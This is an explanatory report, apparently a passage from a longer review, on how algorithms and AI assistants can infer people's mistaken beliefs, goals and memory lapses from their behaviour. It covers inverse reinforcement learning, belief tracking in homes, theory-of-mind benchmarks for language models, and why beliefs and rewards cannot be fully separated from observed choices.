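The same assumption would cause an error with the walker, because an algorithm that treated her as an expert would conclude that the rock really is slippery. How well informed a person is determines whether their behaviour reveals how the world works or only what they believe about it, and the equations are almost the same in both cases. *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning* (2024) continues the work with experts, using their near-optimal choices to improve an estimate of the true dynamics.

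Reddy and colleagues adapted Herman's joint algorithm to learn false beliefs, and compared it with their own two-stage algorithm on the grid with consistently mixed-up controls. They scored each method by the true reward that a policy earned when it pursued the inferred reward. The joint method did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method, partly because the two-stage method was given the rewards on its training tasks. The two-stage method can also run with unknown rewards in principle, but Reddy and colleagues found that this usually made the correct dynamics too difficult to learn.

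*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains why it is hard to estimate rewards and believed dynamics together from actions. An algorithm designed only to make the observed actions look good can raise the reward of the states they lead to, or it can change the believed dynamics so that they lead to better states. Unless both adjustments are constrained, the algorithm cannot distinguish a high reward from false optimism about the dynamics. The paper extends joint estimation from small tables of states to high-dimensional problems and adds a prior to constrain the estimates, so the results depend partly on that prior.

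### Evidence from inside the brain

Research on brain-machine interfaces avoids some of these difficulties because the experimenters design the device and choose the goal. In a 2013 study, Golub and colleagues jointly estimated the subject's internal model, the subject's moment-to-moment belief about where the device was, and the delay in visual feedback. A follow-up, *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control* (Golub, Yu and Chase, 2015), measured how much of the subjects' error a mistaken model could explain.

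Two rhesus monkeys moved a cursor to targets using activity in the motor cortex. The device followed the rule

xₜ = A·xₜ₋₁ + B·uₜ + b,

where x is the cursor's position and velocity and u is the recorded neural activity. The monkeys saw the cursor's movements about a tenth of a second late. Golub and colleagues assumed that each monkey predicted the cursor's current position with its own versions of A, B and b and then aimed straight at the target from there. They chose the versions that made the neural commands fit this description best.

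Most of the apparent errors in aim disappeared when the researchers interpreted the commands through these internal models. On trials not used to fit the models, the mismatch between the internal model and the device explained about 70% of one monkey's cursor errors and 59% of the other's. On some trials, the cursor took a roundabout route and the monkey seemed to have lost interest, but its commands were aimed at the target all along when interpreted through its internal model.

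When Golub and colleagues fitted their models to the cursor's velocity instead of the neural activity, the models explained almost none of the errors. The neural activity was the monkeys' commands, while the velocity was the result of those commands. This doesn't rule out an assistant that can only watch behaviour, because a joystick user's commands are the movements of the stick, which the assistant can record. The result is a good reason to record those movements as well as where the robot went.

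### Which limits later work has removed

Recent theory has dropped the assumption that people follow softmax choice. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that the behaviour of a sufficiently capable agent determines the dynamics of its environment to within a known error. Their algorithm gives the agent a series of goals, each of which it can meet in either of two incompatible ways. Its choice shows which way is more likely to succeed, and enough of these choices narrow down the underlying probabilities. For a transition with true probability P, the error is at most

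√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where n is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle. The failure rate δ measures how far its chance of success can fall short of the best possible. If P is 0.10 and the agent never falls short, the bound is 0.42 for two-step goals and about 0.04 for goals of 101 steps. Even if δ is 0.5, the bound for the longer goals is only 0.06.

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent's choices reveal nothing useful about the size of these probabilities if all its goals concern the very next state. The walker's single choice of path is more informative because her penalties are numbers, whereas a goal that she either meets or misses gives no numerical scale. If she goes inland, she must think the chance of danger exceeds 0.04.

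The proof requires the agent to succeed often enough in the real environment, but not to be rational, so it recovers the real environment. Someone with a serious misconception may fail at many of the goals, which makes δ large and the bound useless. The same either-or questions might reveal a mistaken person's beliefs if they always chose what seemed more likely to work, but the theorem doesn't cover this. The original proof also assumed that the agent could see the full state and never chose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result beyond those conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) makes the less favourable assumption that behaviour only partly determines an agent's model, and examines which actions remain possible given that uncertainty.

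Knowing the person's rewards is still the hardest requirement to meet outside a laboratory. Knowing the walker's destination isn't enough, because the inference also depends on how bad she thinks a fall would be. Suppose her behaviour implies an expected loss of 10 from the risk of falling. If she gives a fall a penalty of 100, she puts its probability at 0.10. An assistant that wrongly assumes a penalty of 50 will conclude that she puts the probability at 0.20.

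Reddy and colleagues also assumed that a person's internal model doesn't change. They thought this reasonable for people who still find a robot hard to control after practising with it, but it is less reasonable for beginners, whose early mistakes and later successes come from different beliefs. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) drops the assumption by estimating the person's starting belief and the rule by which it changes.

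Algorithms can still estimate only a limited number of beliefs. Reddy and colleagues reported a limit of seven dynamics parameters in continuous tasks, although their point-mass model had eight adjustable coefficients, and said that larger models would need better priors. Models of rewards can be much larger. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips.

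A recovered model may also differ from what the person believes. Reddy and colleagues point out that someone might understand the real dynamics perfectly but plan with a simpler version because the full one takes too much effort. Telling that person how the controls work would do little good. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) includes attention in its model of how people plan, which may help to distinguish a fact that someone overlooks from one they don't believe.

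Most of these algorithms also assume that the person knows the current state, though Golub's estimates where the monkey thinks the cursor is. If the walker knows that dry rock is safe but wrongly thinks the rock is wet today, inverse soft Q-learning will infer from her detour that she believes dry rock is slippery. It will then predict that she will also go inland tomorrow, even if she can see by then that the rock is dry.

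## How can an assistant track what a person believes about the present situation?

A person's beliefs about rules tend to change slowly, so an assistant can gather evidence about them over many tasks. But a single glance can change what the person believes about the facts, so the assistant has to track what they have seen, missed and forgotten.

A woman leaves her keys on a shelf in the hall and goes out to the garden. While she is there, her housemate moves the keys to the kitchen, in view of a home robot. If she didn't notice, she still thinks the keys are in the hall, even though she understands how keys, shelves and housemates behave.

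### When the person can't see the whole state

The Markov decision process assumes that the person knows the current state. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, drops this assumption. It adds a set of possible observations and a rule O(o|s), which gives the probability of observation o in state s. The person holds a state belief b(s) and revises it after each action a and observation o:

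b′(s′) ∝ O(o|s′) · Σ T(s′|s,a) · b(s).

The sum over the earlier states s predicts the present state from the dynamics. The factor O(o|s′) then corrects this prediction using what the person saw. The three parts of an internal model appear here as T, b and O.

Suppose the woman is 90% sure that her keys are in the hall and 10% sure that they are in the kitchen. She glances at the hall shelf on her way past and doesn't see them. If she would notice keys on the shelf 80% of the time, the hall's weight falls to 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, while the kitchen's stays at 0.10. Dividing each by the total gives the hall 64% and the kitchen 36%. She may well go back for a second look, which an assistant would fail to predict if it assumed that one glance had ruled out the hall.

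### Scoring beliefs and goals together

In *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum extended their inverse planning model, which inferred only goals, to people who can see only part of their surroundings. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues then inferred beliefs, desires and perceptions together in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017).

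The method lists pairs of a belief and a goal, works out what someone with each pair would probably do, and compares that with what the person did. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, give the calculation for a single step. Without their final sum over goals, it is

P(b,g|s,a) ∝ P(a|b,g) · P(g) · Σ P(b|b⁻,o) · P(o|s) · P(b⁻).

The sum over the person's possible earlier beliefs b⁻ and the observations o they might have made gives the probability that they now hold belief b. P(g) is the probability that they have goal g, and P(a|b,g) is the probability that someone with this belief and goal would take action a.

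Suppose the woman comes in from the garden and is equally likely to want her keys or a book, which she knows is in the kitchen. The robot assigns a 10% probability that she saw the housemate move the keys. Assume that she feels certain about which of the two locations the keys are in, and that 95% of the time people walk to the room where they think the thing they want is. She walks to the hall.

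| Goal and belief | Before | Probability of walking to the hall | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the keys, thinks they are in the hall | 45% | 0.95 | 0.4275 | 94% |
| Wants the keys, knows they are in the kitchen | 5% | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.5% |
| Wants the book, thinks the keys are in the hall | 45% | 0.05 | 0.0225 | 5% |
| Wants the book, knows the keys are in the kitchen | 5% | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.5% |

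The robot can conclude from one short walk that she almost certainly wants her keys and is wrong about where they are. If it had assumed that she knew about the move, it would have expected her to walk to the kitchen under either goal. Her walk to the hall would then have been equally surprising under both, and the robot would have learned nothing about her goal.

The timing of what a person sees also matters. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) adapts a task from Baker's 2011 study. A person starts in a room where they can see a Chinese restaurant and walks until they can also see a Japanese one. Then they turn back, pass up a Mexican restaurant and eat at the Chinese one. If the Japanese restaurant was closed, they probably like Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. If it was open, the same walk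 doesn't suggest any strong preference. An observer who looks only at the final choice will conclude in both cases that the person loves Chinese food.

In Baker's study, people's own judgements correlated strongly with the model's, so the calculation seems to capture how people reason about each other in small settings. It takes much more computation in larger ones. If a house has 20 objects and each could be in any of 10 places, there are 10²⁰ possible arrangements, and a person's state belief assigns a probability to each one. The assistant must also work out what the person would do under each belief it considers.

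Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, trained a neural network to infer beliefs directly. Simulated pedestrians walked to 24 places, and some of them wrongly believed that certain places were closed. The network compares an agent's long-run habits with its five most recent trips. Someone who has stopped going to a café they often visited, for example, may think it has closed. When the researchers edited an inferred belief to mark a place as closed, the predicted chance of a visit fell, though in a complicated way. Training required the true beliefs of every pedestrian, and the researchers point out that no real-world dataset contains such labels.

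Another extension allows for the person being wrong about the rules as well as the facts. Inverse rational control assumes that a person acts optimally in their own POMDP, which may differ from the real one, and searches for the version that makes their actions most probable. Wu, Kwon and colleagues (2020) developed the approach in *Rational thoughts in neural codes*, and Kwon, Daptardar and colleagues (2020) applied it to continuous movement in *Inverse rational control with partially observable continuous nonlinear dynamics*. The walker may take her detour because she thinks the rock is wet today or because she thinks dry rock is slippery, and this kind of algorithm can at least represent both explanations.

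### A user who forgets

The users in Kwon's model may misunderstand the world, but they remember everything they have observed. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models users who forget. The paper's example is someone who looks for a mislaid phone in several seemingly irrelevant places. Each search makes sense given what the person remembers, and looks irrational only to someone with a better memory of where the phone was.

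The simulated user moves through a T-shaped maze. It starts in a hallway that leads up to two arms, and a room below the hallway contains an object, such as a ball. The user earns a reward for reaching the arm with the matching object, but the reward shrinks with every step. The user can see only the 3-by-3 block of squares around it. If it has a perfect memory, its best plan is to step down once, see the object and go straight to the matching arm.

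At every step, the user forgets each stored sighting of the object with probability θ, the decay rate, which ranges from 0 (never forgets) to 1 (forgets at once). The user also recomputes its belief at every step from whatever is left in memory, because the usual update carries the last belief forward, and that belief could rest on a sighting the user has since forgotten.

At a decay rate of 0.4, a sighting has a 22% chance of lasting three steps. If the user has three sightings in memory, the chance that at least one lasts that long is 52%. Looking several times therefore helps, and users that Zhu and colleagues trained at this rate learned to do so. At 0.7, users went back to the room to check again. At 1.0, they skipped the room and guessed, since they would immediately forget anything they saw there.

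An assistant watching such a user has to estimate both the decay rate, which stays the same, and the content of the user's memory, which changes at every step. Zhu and colleagues do this with a nested particle filter. A particle filter represents uncertainty with a collection of weighted guesses, and a nested one keeps a separate collection of guesses about memory for each guess about the decay rate.

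1. Start with a list of possible decay rates, all with equal weight. For each rate, create a set of guesses about what the user remembers.
2. When the user makes a new observation, add it to every guessed memory. Then delete stored sightings at random, at the decay rate that the guess belongs to.
3. For each guessed memory, calculate the state belief that a user with this memory would hold.
4. Calculate how likely a user with this belief would be to take the action that the real user took. This uses softmax choice, with a policy worked out in advance for each decay rate.
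5. Multiply the weight of each guessed memory by this probability, and multiply the weight of each decay rate by the weighted average over its guessed memories. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and return to step 2.

For example, suppose users who still remember the ball turn back 2% of the time, and users who have forgotten it turn back 60% of the time. A user sees the ball once and turns back towards the room three steps later. At a decay rate of 0, every guessed memory still contains the ball, so the average probability of turning back is 2%. At a rate of 0.7, only about 3% of the guessed memories still contain it, so the average is about 58%. This single action therefore multiplies the odds of a rate of 0.7 over a rate of 0 by about 29.

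Zhu and colleagues tested the filter on users with decay rates from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. After 100 steps, the mean of the estimated distribution differed from the true rate by 0.0087. This error had fallen 90% from its first-step value by step 45 and 95% by step 78. Similar users were harder to distinguish early on. In a run with a true rate of 0.4, the weight first gathered on both 0.4 and 0.6, because users with these rates often act alike, and the filter needed more observations to settle on 0.4.

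These results come from favourable conditions. The simulated users forgot in exactly the way the filter assumed, and their true decay rate was always on the filter's list. The assistant also knew the dynamics of the maze and received the same observations as the user, so it only had to work out what the user had forgotten. The experiment shows that a user's actions in this maze carry enough information to recover the decay rate, but not whether people forget in this way. Zhu and colleagues think their memory rule is probably too simple for realistic users, though they used the estimates to train an assistant that chooses between reminding, advising and staying quiet.

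### Working out what a person has seen

A robot in a real house has to infer what a person sees from where they are and which way they are facing. In *Inferring belief states in partially-observable human-robot teams* (2024), Kolb and Feigh first studied the problem in a two-dimensional cooking game. Their system used logical rules to infer what a player believed, and they compared several ways of predicting players' answers to questions about the situation.

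*Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tracks a person's beliefs in three-dimensional houses. A robot keeps one map of where objects are according to its own camera and another of where the person probably thinks they are. Both maps start from the same layout. When the person comes into view, the robot uses their hips and shoulders to estimate where they are looking, because the head is hard to read from across a room. It then copies the current locations of objects in their field of view, except those hidden by walls, into the person's map. If the robot loses sight of the person for a while, it plots a plausible route between where it last saw them and where they reappeared, and assumes they saw whatever was visible along the way.

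In the woman's case, the robot would update its own map when it saw the keys move. Her map would still show the keys in the hall until she faced the kitchen counter.

The researchers tested the system in VirtualHome, a household simulator, with a scenario they called "Parents are Out!" A person leaves a tidy house and comes back to find most objects in new places. They walk through the rooms for about a minute while the robot follows. The robot's estimates of where the person believed each object to be were off by an average of 0.36 metres. Some of this error came from the simulator, since a similar walk through an unchanged house also produced errors of up to 0.25 metres.

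Giving the robot perfect information about the objects and the person's pose and route made almost no difference, so the cameras and object detectors were not the main source of error in this test. But the robot followed closely behind the person, which left few gaps in its observations to fill. The simulated person also noticed everything in view and matched objects to memories by the same rule as the robot. Real people can look straight at their keys without noticing them, or forget where they saw them an hour ago.

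Kolb and colleagues then used the two maps to decide what to tell the person. The robot listed objects that were too far from where the person probably thought they were, and a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, picked the ones that mattered for a given activity. If the person was about to cook, for example, the robot might mention the missing pan but not the book. The researchers compared the model's choices for nine activities with a hand-written list of relevant objects. When the model considered one object at a time and reasoned step by step, 77% of its picks were relevant, but it found only 41% of the relevant objects. When it considered the whole list at once, only 56% of its picks were relevant, but it found 86% of the relevant objects. Kolb and colleagues preferred the first version because they expect people to mind wrong recommendations more than missing ones.

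They also ran the system on a real robot, a Stretch RE2, which could map objects, identify a person and infer what that person believed. They didn't score these inferences because that would have required knowing the person's actual beliefs, for example by asking the person to mark objects on a map. They note that nobody has collected a dataset of this kind in a realistic home or workplace.

### Language models as estimators of belief

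Zhu's filter and Kolb's maps both need a designer to decide in advance which facts matter. Language models can read an ordinary description of a situation and suggest what someone in it might believe, which makes them attractive for settings that nobody has modelled.

Researchers first tested this ability with false-belief tasks, which psychologists designed for children. A character puts an object in one place, someone moves it while the character is away, and the child says where the character believes it is. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a study by Kosinski found that GPT-4 solved about as many of these tasks as six-year-olds do. Ullman showed in 2023 that small changes to the tasks could make GPT-3.5 fail. In one task, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent so that the character could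 see the popcorn. In many such altered tasks, GPT-3.5 failed to recognise that the change affected what the character would believe.

Current models do much better, but they still make mistakes. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang et al., 2026) tested four of them in October 2026 on stories in which characters miss events, deceive each other or misperceive things. The simplest questions ask what one character believes, which is also what an assistant most often needs to know about its user. The paper compared direct answers, step-by-step reasoning and a method called HopTrace, in which the language model only records who saw or heard what, and an ordinary program then looks up the latest event that shaped the character's belief.

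| Model, October 2026 | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | HopTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92% | 94% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 93% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 98% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60% | 76% | 94% |

The direct-answer column covers stories and dialogues, while the other two cover only stories, so part of the difference may come from the material. Even so, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 appear to gain a lot from reasoning before they answer. For most models, HopTrace adds little to step-by-step reasoning on these questions. The average is 91.8% with HopTrace and 90.3% with step-by-step reasoning alone.

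HopTrace's advantage over step-by-step reasoning is larger for questions about what one character thinks another character thinks, and so on through four people. HopTrace averaged 70.3% on these questions, while step-by-step reasoning averaged 39.3%. People find these questions hard too. In a small pilot, participants who couldn't reread the stories correctly answered a third of the questions across all levels.

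You et al. also replaced the language models' records with correct ones on 90 questions, and accuracy rose from 73.1% to 100%. The mistakes therefore came from recording who knew what, the same job Kolb's robot does with a camera. HopTrace doesn't use a character's behaviour as evidence of what they believe. If the story doesn't say whether the woman saw her housemate move the keys, HopTrace can't infer this from her walk to the hall.

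### Combining language models with inverse planning

AutoToM infers a person's beliefs and goals from their behaviour. It uses a language model to suggest a few possible beliefs and goals and to estimate each probability in the inverse-planning formula, then combines the estimates by Bayes' rule. For each question, it starts with as few parts of the formula as possible and adds others, or earlier events, if the answer is still too uncertain.

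In one of AutoToM's test stories, a florist named Kavya sees a batch of fresh roses, and a monkey then damages them without her knowledge. She starts to arrange a bouquet with them. AutoToM first models only the state of the roses, what Kavya observed and what she believes, and assigns a 50% probability to her thinking that the roses are fresh. It then adds her goal and her action to the model. She wants a beautiful bouquet and is using these roses, which is good evidence that she thinks they are undamaged.

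Across five sets of test questions, AutoToM with GPT-4o answered 80.9% correctly in 2025, and GPT-4o alone answered 63.4%. The gap was widest on MMToM-QA, which asks about people searching for objects in an apartment. AutoToM scored 75.5% on it, and GPT-4o alone scored 44%.

Gelpí and colleagues found a similar advantage in the restaurant task. When the Japanese restaurant turned out to be closed, their combination of GPT-4o and inverse planning assigned a 48.4% probability to the correct order of preferences, out of 20 candidates. GPT-4o alone assigned it 1.2%. They also compared having the language model do the final calculation with having a program do it. Using a program helped some of the smaller models considerably but made no difference for GPT-4o, so much of the benefit for a capable model seems to come from considering each hypothesis separately.

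These gains may be smaller today, because GPT-4o is more than two years old and current models reason at length before they answer. The October 2026 results suggest that such reasoning closes most of the gap on simple questions about what someone saw. They don't test inference from actions, so they don't show how much explicit inverse planning would still add there.

Speed is also a problem for an assistant that has to keep up with someone moving around a house. AutoToM needs several calls to a language model for each question. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, instead use inverse planning to train a small language model, which can then produce its estimate in one pass. During training, the model sees a person's actions and proposes several hypotheses m about their mental state, each with a probability q. It receives the reward

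Σ q · log[P(a|m) · P(m)] − Σ q · log q.

The first part favours hypotheses that are plausible in advance and would make the person's actions likely. A planner or another language model estimates these probabilities, so nobody has to label what the person was thinking. The second part is the entropy of the probabilities the model assigns to the hypotheses. Entropy is higher when the model spreads probability over several hypotheses, so this part discourages the model from settling on one explanation too soon.

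In the table for the woman and her keys, a model that put all its probability on the leading explanation would get a reward of log 0.4275, or −0.850. A model that gave the four explanations the probabilities in the last column would get log 0.455, or −0.787, the highest reward possible with these four. The best strategy in training is therefore to report the probabilities given by Bayes' rule.

In MindZero's tests, small models trained in this way were more accurate and faster than methods that do inverse planning on the spot. MindZero also includes a study in which a trained model helped people in real time. In the grid-world tests, however, the model had to infer which two blocks someone wanted to put together, so these tests are better evidence about inferring goals than about detecting mistaken beliefs.

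### Answering questions and helping

A model that can answer questions about someone's beliefs may still fail to use those answers when it acts. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) tested both abilities on the same household tasks. In each task, two or more agents have access to different rooms, hold different private information and can send only a limited number of messages. One agent might know which cabinet an object belongs in, while only another agent can reach it. The first has to realise that the second doesn't know where the object goes, and tell it in time. The researchers scored whether the agents completed the task, and afterwards asked each agent what another one knew.

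Juneja and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, o3 and two Gemini models. On the harder half of the tasks, the models correctly answered an average of 45% of the questions about other agents' knowledge, but completed only 3.3% to 8.3% of the tasks. No model completed the same task in all three attempts. Lack of physical skill is unlikely to explain the low completion rates, because the researchers had kept only tasks that agents could complete when they shared all the information.

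The researchers traced 37 of the 40 failures they examined to poor coordination over who knew what. In one case, an agent sent the number of the right cabinet only after its partner had put the object in the wrong one. In another, an agent opened a fridge as planned but never told the teammates who needed to know.

The gap between answering and acting doesn't appear in every result. In the standard half of the tests, Gemini-Flash completed 42.5% of the tasks and answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and Gemini-Pro also did better at acting than at answering. The harder tasks came from a process that built on earlier models' failures, which would lower completion rates in particular. All the partners were language models, so the results don't show how well these systems would keep track of a person. Scores are also low in tests with simulated people who need help at particular moments.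 In Zhang, Wan and colleagues' *MindHelper* (2026), the best system had a task accuracy of 14.36%.

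## Can a wrong belief be told apart from a wrong goal?

An assistant can estimate a person's beliefs if it already knows their rewards, and the two-stage method relies on tasks where it knows them. Without such tasks, the assistant may be unable to tell whether a strange choice comes from a mistaken belief or an unusual goal.

It also isn't obvious what makes a goal wrong. Suppose an observer sees the walker heading inland and thinks she shouldn't want to avoid the cliff. Avoiding it may be an instrumental goal based on a false belief that the rock is wet, and telling her it is dry would correct that belief.

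Alternatively, she may know the rock is dry and want only to reach the village quickly, but make a mistake in her planning. For example, she might wrongly carry a one when adding up the stages of the short path, and get a penalty of 14 instead of 4. She needs to check her sums, and telling her about the rock won't help because she already knows it is dry.

Or she may simply hate edges, and would go inland even if she were certain she couldn't fall. No fact about the rock shows that she is wrong, though an observer may find her choice silly. David Hume made a similar distinction in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He thought a passion could be unreasonable only if it rested on belief in something that doesn't exist (in this report's terms, a false state belief) or on a mistake about causes and effects (false dynamics).

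These walkers need different help. An assistant that mistakes a dislike of edges for a false belief will keep explaining the rock to someone who already understands it. If it mistakes a false belief for a dislike of edges, it will let a frightened person take a pointless detour for years.

### One walk, two explanations

A walker who believes the chance of falling is 0.10 behaves exactly like one who knows the rock is dry but dislikes edges and assigns them a penalty of 10.

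| | Fears a fall (p = 0.10) | Knows the rock is dry but dislikes edges |
|---|---|---|
| Time and effort on the short path | −4 | −4 |
| Expected loss from falling | −10 | 0 |
| Dislike of the edge | 0 | −10 |
| Value of the short path | −14 | −14 |
| Value of the long path | −8 | −8 |
| Probability of going inland | 0.9975 | 0.9975 |

The last row comes from softmax choice with β = 1, which gives 1/(1 + e⁻⁶).

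Watching more walks doesn't help the assistant tell the two explanations apart. Suppose it initially assigns the false belief three times the probability of the dislike. Each trip inland is equally probable under both explanations, so observing one leaves the odds at three to one. The same is true of a rare trip along the cliff, which has a probability of 0.0025 under both. After a thousand walks, the assistant can predict her next walk very accurately, but its odds on the reason for it are still three to one.

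Combinations of belief and dislike fit equally well. If p is her estimated chance of falling and d is the strength of her dislike, any pair with 100p + d = 10 gives the same values, such as p = 0.06 and d = 4. The arithmetic slip also gives −14 and −8 if she repeats it or relies on a total she once got wrong.

### Counting the unknowns

This tie is not a quirk of a tiny example. Take a problem with 10 states and 4 actions in each. An observer who watches for long enough learns the policy, which has 30 free numbers: three for each state, since the four probabilities must add up to 1. An explanation of the policy has many more:

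- 40 rewards, one for each action in each state;
- 360 transition probabilities, since each of the 40 state–action pairs has 10 possible next states and the last probability follows from the other nine;
- 1 discount factor.

Thirty known numbers can't determine 401 unknown ones. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust make the same comparison for the general case, counting slightly differently, and conclude that behaviour only partly identifies the reward, the beliefs and the discount factor. More data would make the 30 numbers more precise but wouldn't add any new ones.

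If the reward can take any form, a person's behaviour is compatible with any beliefs about the dynamics. One reward that always fits is the logarithm of the person's own choice probabilities, R(s,a) = log π(a|s), as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out. For the walker, this is about −0.002 for the inland path and −6.002 for the cliff path. Under this reward, the soft value of every state is log Σ π(a|s) = log 1 = 0, so the believed dynamics don't affect the calculation. The walker's choice is then explained entirely by a preference for going inland, whatever she believes about the rock.

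This problem also arises in travel research. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of route and activity choice, warns that a learned reward can include the effects of beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. If drivers avoid a tunnel because they wrongly expect a queue, a model that ignores their expectations will represent their avoidance as a dislike of tunnels.

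Asking people to compare options has a similar limitation. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), comparisons reveal only differences in reward, and only for the kinds of options people compared. Many rewards can still explain the same answers.

### Rewards that fit even when the dynamics are known

Economists often reduce the number of unknowns by assuming rational expectations, that is, that people's beliefs about the dynamics are correct. This assumption misled the assistant about the frightened walker. Even where it is true, some ambiguity remains, because the 10-state problem still has 40 unknown rewards and only 30 known numbers when the dynamics and discount factor are known.

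The ten extra unknowns, one for each state, correspond to a way of changing the reward known as potential-based shaping:

R̃(s,a) = R(s,a) + Φ(s) − γ·Σ T(s′|s,a)·Φ(s′).

The potential Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each state. The new reward R̃ adds Φ(s) when the person acts in state s and subtracts the discounted average potential of the next state. Acting in that next state adds its potential back, so the two terms cancel, and the long-run value of every action in state s rises by the same amount, Φ(s). Softmax choice depends only on the differences between these values, so the policy stays the same.

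*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) presents a stronger result from Magnac and Thesmar's work in econometrics. Two rewards produce the same softmax policy under the same dynamics and discount factor if and only if they differ by a shaping term of this kind.

Suppose a better-informed walker knows the rock is dry and takes the short path. The path has two stages, from the fork to a viewpoint and from the viewpoint to the village, and each has a penalty of 2. If we ignore discounting and set Φ to 10 at the viewpoint and 0 everywhere else, the reward becomes −12 for the first stage and +8 for the second. The total is still −4, so the new reward predicts the same choice, but it describes someone who hates walking to the viewpoint and loves walking from there to the village.

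Now suppose a footbridge opens, so that the first stage leads straight to the village. The walker's true value for this route is −2, and she takes it. Under the shaped reward, the route is worth −12 and the inland path is still worth −8, so an assistant that had inferred this reward would expect her to go inland.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* states the general point that rewards that fit equally well under one set of dynamics can predict different behaviour under another. This is a serious problem for an assistant that corrects beliefs. Telling the frightened walker that the rock is dry changes the dynamics she plans with, even though the ground stays the same. Her p falls from 0.10 to 0. The assistant then has to predict how she will respond, and rewards that fit her earlier behaviour equally well can give different predictions.

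Economists often remove the remaining ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action, called an anchor, in each state. In a study of serialized fiction described in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for example, the anchor was the decision to stop reading, and its reward was fixed at 0. Fixing ten rewards leaves 30 to estimate from 30 numbers. Kang describes the anchor as a mere normalization, since it doesn't restrict the preferences that the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both are right, because a model with a wrong anchor can fit current behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people will do when the dynamics change.

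### When the planning may be at fault

So far, the observer has known how the person turns beliefs and rewards into choices, apart from one arithmetic slip. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) ask what an observer could infer without assuming anything about how rational the person is.

They give the observer every advantage. It knows the environment, and it already knows what the person would do in every state, so it has nothing left to learn from watching. Its only task is to split the policy π into a reward R and a planner p, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy, so that

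p(R) = π.

The planner includes everything that comes between what a person wants and what they do, such as biases, forgetfulness, poor foresight and false beliefs. The walker's estimate of 0.10 is part of her planner, so telling a wrong belief from a wrong goal is a special case of this problem.

Their first theorem is that every reward is compatible with every policy, because for any policy there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward is. Observing the person in more environments won't necessarily help, because they might plan badly in those as well.

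An assistant can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously, either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result that, whatever the assistant does, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour. Regret is the difference between the best achievable outcome and the one the assistant achieves.

### Does the simplest explanation win?

Scientists face a version of this problem whenever they fit a curve to data, since infinitely many curves pass through the same points. They usually prefer a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this won't work here:

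1. Measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.
2. Any planner and reward that fit a person's behaviour also determine the policy, because applying the planner to the reward gives the policy. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
3. Some absurd explanations consist of the policy plus a few lines of code, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be.
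4. The explanation that people would consider reasonable contains a lot of information that isn't in the policy, so it is more complex.
5. A preference for simplicity will therefore favour an absurd explanation over the reasonable one.

Suppose the walker always goes inland. Three absurd explanations of her behaviour are as follows.

| Explanation | Planner | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't care about anything | Goes inland whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
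| She wants to do whatever she does | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for going inland, 0 for the cliff |
| She hates what she does and always picks what she hates | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for going inland, 0 for the cliff |

A more alarming explanation reverses both halves of the reasonable one. The penalties become rewards of 4 for the short path, 8 for the long one and 100 for a fall, and the planner always chooses the path with the lowest expected value. With a 0.10 chance of falling, the short path is worth 14 and the long path 8, so she goes inland. On this account she wants to fall off the cliff but always chooses the path that serves her goals worse, and a helpful assistant would guide her to the edge. Two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of a program, so we can't rule this explanation out by preferring simpler ones.

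Armstrong and Mindermann prove the results about the absurd and reversed explanations for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They also show that the basic problem remains if the measure of complexity includes the program's running time.

Step 4 is only a conjecture. One argument for it is that a reasonable explanation must specify each bias in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to include the strength of the effect for each product and each person. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and that people sometimes revise these judgements after hearing a counterargument. And nobody has yet found a simple rule for extracting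 goals from behaviour, despite a very long search.

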